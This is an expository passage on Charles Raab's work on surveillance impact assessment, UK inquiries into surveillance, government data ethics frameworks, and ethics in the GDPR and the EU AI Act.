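A full assessment takes time and money. SAPIENT, a European research project in which Wright took part, tested a surveillance impact assessment on four surveillance projects and then produced a shorter version. In *A guide to surveillance impact assessment*, Wright, Kroener and colleagues found the full process unsuitable for small companies. An organisation can match the effort to the risk, and a police force with a network of cameras has less excuse for a short assessment than a shop with one camera. But a shorter assessment is more likely to drop the consultation and the wider social questions, which take the most work and are the reason for doing an assessment.

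The vagueness is harder to fix, because an assessor can check whether a database is encrypted but has no agreed way to measure harm to democracy. Wright and Raab admitted that their tables of principles and harms were indicative, and that people might disagree about which principles apply to which type of privacy. They also saw a danger that the new principles would remain "mere celebratory rhetoric", partly because it is often unclear who has a duty to respect them. In response, they turned the principles into questions for the organisation. *Questioning surveillance* (Wright, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), which Raab co-wrote with seven others, supplies questions about necessity, proportionality and consultation. Good questions can reveal harms that officials had overlooked, but they do not establish how bad an answer has to be before the project should stop.

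Another problem is that the organisation carrying out the assessment usually wants the project to go ahead. Publication and outside review make it harder to hide a bad result, but an organisation that is free to skip the assessment can skip these too. It was up to Parliament to decide whether the law should require an assessment, and Raab took part in two inquiries that dealt with this question.

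### Two inquiries and their results

The Information Commissioner commissioned the first, the Surveillance Studies Network's *A Report on the Surveillance Society* (2006). The network traced surveillance to ordinary bureaucracy and business, which had kept records for efficiency and control, rather than to a plot. It acknowledged that accurate records could also protect people's rights. Raab contributed the chapter on regulation. He supported privacy impact assessments and raised the idea of a wider assessment of surveillance, six years before he and Wright worked it out in detail. The Commissioner adopted the narrower privacy impact assessment in a 2007 handbook. Raab and his colleagues updated the report in 2010, and the Commissioner presented the update to Parliament. The Commissioner asked for privacy impact assessments of new laws that affect privacy, and for Parliament to check later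 how those laws had worked.

The second inquiry was by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, which Raab served as a Specialist Adviser. Advisers help a committee understand the evidence, but its members decide what to recommend. In *Surveillance: Citizens and the State*, published in February 2009, the committee recommended that the law require government departments to publish a full, independent privacy impact assessment before adopting any new surveillance or data collection scheme. It also wanted statutory rules for CCTV, more judicial oversight of surveillance by public authorities, and a joint committee of both Houses to examine the state's surveillance powers. Raab later pointed out that the inquiry had not covered national security, the subject that Snowden's disclosures made urgent.

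In its reply that May, the government preferred to keep privacy impact assessments as an administrative requirement for central departments, and it did not legislate to make them compulsory. Parliament did not set up the joint committee either. The next government went further in some respects with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which created a code of practice and a commissioner for surveillance cameras, and made councils obtain a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance. Both measures resemble what the Lords had asked for, but the parties in the new coalition had campaigned on civil liberties, so it is hard to say how much the Lords committee influenced the Act.

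In 2018, the GDPR and the UK's Data Protection Act made assessment compulsory for any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The duty extends to the police, so a force planning the cameras in the illustration would almost certainly have to carry out an assessment. But data protection law does not require the force to publish the result, and the assessment concerns risks to individuals from the use of their data. The force could meet its duty without considering how the cameras would affect the district as a community, or political life.

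## What has Raab said and done about data ethics and artificial intelligence?

Data ethics is the study of how data and algorithms should be used, including in cases the law doesn't cover. For example, a council may be allowed to predict which families are at risk of violence, but it still has to decide whether it should. Raab has written about such decisions since about 2016, and most of his work on artificial intelligence is about data ethics.

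### A framework for civil servants

The Cabinet Office's *Data Science Ethical Framework* (2016) offered civil servants guidance on data projects and "the confidence to innovate with data". GDS's *Updating the Data Science Ethical Framework* (2017) lists the framework's six principles. Teams should start with a clear user need and public benefit, intrude as little as necessary, build robust models, be alert to public perceptions, be as open and accountable as possible, and keep data secure. According to Open Policy's *Data dilemmas* (2016), the government consulted academics, think tanks, campaigners and industry, and commissioned public workshops and a survey.

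Raab and Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant on privacy and information technology, thought the result was inadequate. That year they published a six-page critique, *Inadequacies in the UK's Data Science Ethical Framework*, in the *European Data Protection Law Review*. The six principles leave some questions open. For instance, they do not rank public benefit against intrusion, and a department could be "alert to public perceptions" simply to avoid bad publicity.

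The framework had some practical use. Essex County Council and its partners were linking records to predict domestic abuse, and Liz Ridler, who led the work, asked whether they would be labelling people to whom nothing had happened. She also saw that failing to share data could allow harm they might have prevented. The framework's checklist led the team to examine the quality of its data, and the team combined one dataset with others because a single source might be skewed. GDS, which reported this example, ran the framework and had reason to report a success. The example shows a more accurate prediction, but it does not settle Ridler's question about whether to make one.

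The government replaced the framework in June 2018 with a Data Ethics Framework. According to The Register's *The only way is ethics* (2018), the new version included questions for civil servants who buy analytics instead of building them, such as what data a supplier had used to train its algorithm. GDS said it had worked closely with reviewers from the British Academy and the Royal Society on the revision, and did not mention Raab or Clarke, so there is little basis for crediting their critique with the change.

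The government revised the framework again in 2020, after what Data in Government's *Updating the Government Data Ethics Framework* (2020) called extensive consultation with users. In December 2025 the government renamed it the Data and AI Ethics Framework. Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) says the principles now cover privacy, safety, environmental sustainability and effects on society, as well as fairness, accountability and transparency. The government also added a self-assessment tool and planned another version for the first half of 2026. The framework is still guidance that teams apply to their own projects.

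### Where codes run out

Raab gave his own view of ethical codes in *Privacy, Security, Surveillance and Regulation* (Raab, 2017), a lecture to Edinburgh informatics students. He pointed out that much of the data in data science is personal, and that organisations gather much of it through surveillance. They use it to build profiles that predict people's behaviour, sometimes wrongly. One of his examples was an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,000 users to see whether this changed their moods. A law professor complained that the company had not obtained informed consent.

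The codes Raab examined were little help with such cases. The UK Research Integrity Office's 2009 code, which his university had adopted, mentioned personal data but not privacy, the internet or social media. A 2008 framework for Edinburgh's humanities and social science researchers described people's explicit written consent as a legal requirement, but Raab noted that neither the UK's Data Protection Act of 1998 nor the GDPR required it.

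He concluded that researchers have to use judgement beyond what the codes cover, because rights and interests conflict, and that ticking boxes is no substitute. He asked whether and how researchers could be trained in such judgement, but did not answer in the lecture. The omission matters because an outsider can check whether a team completed a form much more easily than whether it judged well. The Essex case also suggests that a checklist can prompt judgement as well as replace it.

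By 2020 there were many more codes. In *Information Privacy, Impact Assessment, and the Place of Ethics*, Raab (2020) described the debate about AI ethics as "flourishing but confusing", with a rush to define principles and frameworks. He reviewed examples of these and of impact assessments that emphasise ethical and social values, and ended by discussing the governance of new technologies and how ethical judgements are made.

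### Ethics inside the law

In *Ethical Dimensions of the GDPR, AI Regulation, and Beyond* (2021), Hielke Hijmans and Raab looked for ethics in the law itself. Hijmans heads the litigation chamber of the Belgian data protection authority, where he enforces the GDPR.

Hijmans and Raab found ethical ideas in many parts of the GDPR, often hidden. One of its recitals, the introductory statements that explain a European law but are not binding by themselves, states that the processing of personal data should serve mankind. Human dignity appears only once, in an article about employment. Fairness is more firmly established, because the GDPR requires all processing to be fair, but Hijmans and Raab called it a highly complex and ambiguous concept.

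Elsewhere the GDPR requires ethical judgements without calling them ethical. A company can sometimes use data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", but someone must judge whether people's rights outweigh that interest. The GDPR's mandatory risk assessments involve similar judgements. A regulator deciding on a fine has to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, a question that Hijmans and Raab connected with the organisation's good will.

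Raab had objected to "balance" as a slogan in the debate about security, but he and Hijmans accepted that data protection law requires some balancing. They wanted this balancing to respect the essence of each right and to count the benefits of privacy to society. For example, a patient who doubts that a clinic will keep her records confidential may give her doctor false information, which makes public statistics based on those records less reliable. They did not settle whether a health service may require people to provide their data for research that could prevent cancer. They thought people should at least have a say, and a stronger claim to one where the data put their rights at risk.

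The GDPR also makes organisations accountable for how they handle data. Alexandru's lecture in *Information Privacy, Accountability and Ethics*, developed from a presentation by Raab, distinguishes how an organisation performs from how it describes its performance. A company could have excellent paperwork and still treat people badly, so Hijmans and Raab took accountability to include respect for the principles behind the GDPR, even where the regulation contains no explicit requirement.

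### Decisions by machine

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, but even then a person can ask for a human to intervene. Hijmans and Raab acknowledged that a machine deciding who may enter a country might avoid an official's prejudices and make fewer mistakes. They were more concerned about the people it gets wrong, who may be unable to find out how it reached its result. They may also find it extremely hard to prove that their case does not fit the category it put them in.

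One of Hijmans and Raab's examples was Bettina Wulff, the former wife of a German president. Google showed degrading terms when people searched for her name, and she had to sue to have them removed. Hijmans and Raab suggested that humans should stay in charge, under the principle of "meaningful human control".

This works only if the human can reject the machine's recommendation. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without seeing the reasons for them adds little protection. The right also does not cover decisions that are only partly automated. In 2021 the UK government asked whether to abolish it, and the Information Commissioner proposed extending it to partly automated decisions instead. Parliament did neither. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the right to human intervention but allowed automated decisions in more circumstances.

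### Is ethics a substitute for regulation?

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for setting up ethics boards and publishing principles to avoid legal regulation. Raab noticed the conditions for this early. In *Information Privacy*, a chapter published in 2017, he described a "turn" from reliance on legal regulation towards ethics, accountability and transparency. Van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020) found that the European Commission used ethics both to protect people from new technologies and to govern innovation, with a growing number of committees, advisory groups and guidelines.

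Hijmans and Raab considered many of the criticisms well argued, and thought it easy to show that businesses and governments put "cosmetic ethical wrappers" on their proposals. But they replied that ethics should complement enforceable law. Compliance comes first, but an organisation that aims only at compliance will tend to do the minimum, and the law gives no clear answer in some new situations.

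This is persuasive as an account of what ethics should do, but less so as a prediction, because a company that wants to do the minimum can ignore its ethical principles too. Hijmans and Raab found it hard to imagine a regulator imposing a large fine for ethical failings that the GDPR does not explicitly cover, but they thought a court might consider such failings in a claim for compensation.

### The draft AI Act

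Hijmans and Raab used the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act to examine how well legislation preserves ethical principles. The Commission's expert group had issued guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, based on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The draft Act sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as some forms of covert manipulation, put the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and left most of the rest to voluntary codes.

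Hijmans and Raab found plenty of ethical language in the draft's introductory material but much less in its articles, which regulators would enforce. The articles did not mention fairness, for instance. They called the ethical language "window-dressing" and suspected that the commitment to protecting rights was weaker than the commitment to promoting AI. They slightly overstated how much was missing from the articles by including transparency, since they also discussed an article that required some AI systems to be transparent.

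For a more systematic comparison, they relied on Clarke, Raab's co-author in 2016, who had scored both documents against 50 principles for responsible AI. The expert group's guidelines scored 74% and the draft Act 50%. These figures give some support to the view that principles were lost when the guidelines were turned into legislation, but Clarke devised the principles himself, and another list might have produced a different gap. Guidelines can also include a principle more easily because nobody has to enforce them.

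Hijmans and Raab also cited Europe's data protection authorities, which had complained that the draft neglected people's rights and remedies. The authorities wanted bans on social scoring and on automated recognition of people in public spaces. They warned that identifying protesters from recordings afterwards could deter people from demonstrating. Raab has similarly argued that surveillance harms political life as well as individuals.

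The Act became law in August 2024 and differs from the draft. It bans social scoring by companies as well as public authorities, but still lets the police use live facial recognition in some serious cases. Public bodies must assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions. These rules meet part of the criticism about rights, but the expert group's ethical principles appear in a recital, where they are not binding by themselves. The bans have applied since February 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

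### The Turing Institute and PATH-AI

Raab was a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute by October 2017, when he gave his lecture on codes. An undated biography from CPDP, a data protection conference, lists him as a current fellow. His University of Edinburgh profile, which mentions his 2024 award and is probably more recent, lists him as a former fellow but still as co-chair of the institute's Data Ethics Group. The government consulted the institute on its 2025 framework, but there is no evidence that Raab contributed to that advice.

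He was also a co-investigator on PATH-AI, a publicly funded project at the institute that compared Britain and Japan on privacy, agency and trust in people's dealings with AI. Such comparisons bear on a problem that Hijmans and Raab did not resolve. They wanted ethical standards to be consistent across borders, because data flows across them, but thought worldwide agreement unlikely. In 2023 Raab and his project colleagues published a working paper on British and Japanese views of data-driven healthcare technologies. He also wrote for the project's blog about government responses to the Covid-19 pandemic.

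### Advice and its limits

Raab has sat on many ethics bodies. He co-chaired the Independent Digital Ethics Panel for Policing and belongs to Police Scotland's Independent Ethics Advisory Panel, according to his University of Edinburgh profile. He was a member of two Scottish Government groups, one on digital identity and one on digital ethics. The profile lists him on the Home Office's Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee, whereas CPDP lists him on the Home Office's Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group.

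Raab's own university provides a smaller example of such a group. Edinburgh was building an "internet of things", a network of connected sensors, and set up an action group on its governance and ethics. In *Ethical and Responsible IoT* (Domínguez, Klein and colleagues, 2020), Raab and his colleagues reviewed three uses of the network against a framework for ethical and responsible practice. They thought the framework could be extended to the university's other data projects and to other research centres. A group like this can raise questions while a system is still easy to change, but here members of the university were reviewing its own projects.

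Independence is a bigger problem for panels that advise police forces and ministries. A panel can object to a new facial recognition system, but the force decides whether to buy it. The force may also choose the panel's members and decide which plans they see. A data protection authority, by contrast, is legally independent and can impose fines. Hijmans and Raab wanted bodies that set ethical standards to be some distance from government, and a group appointed by a department to advise on its own technology hardly meets that condition. They proposed that ethics committees might advise data protection authorities without replacing them. The advice would then go to a body with the power to act on it, at least where personal data are involved.

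Raab's seats on panels show that public bodies valued his expertise, but not that they followed his advice. Showing that they did would require a published recommendation and a decision that changed because of it. Even then, the advice would be the panel's, and Raab's part in it might be impossible to identify.

### AI safety

On 13 November 2023, less than two weeks after the UK held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Raab published *Reflections on "Safe" AI* on CRISP's blog. It is the only title about AI safety among the publications listed on his University of Edinburgh profile. None is plainly about catastrophic risks from AI or about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

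Raab has mostly discussed harms closer to everyday life. In his 2017 lecture he cited a British standard on robots that counts stress, deception and humiliation as ethical harms. With Hijmans he wrote about discrimination, mistaken decisions and the surveillance of protest. The latest publications on the profile date from 2023.
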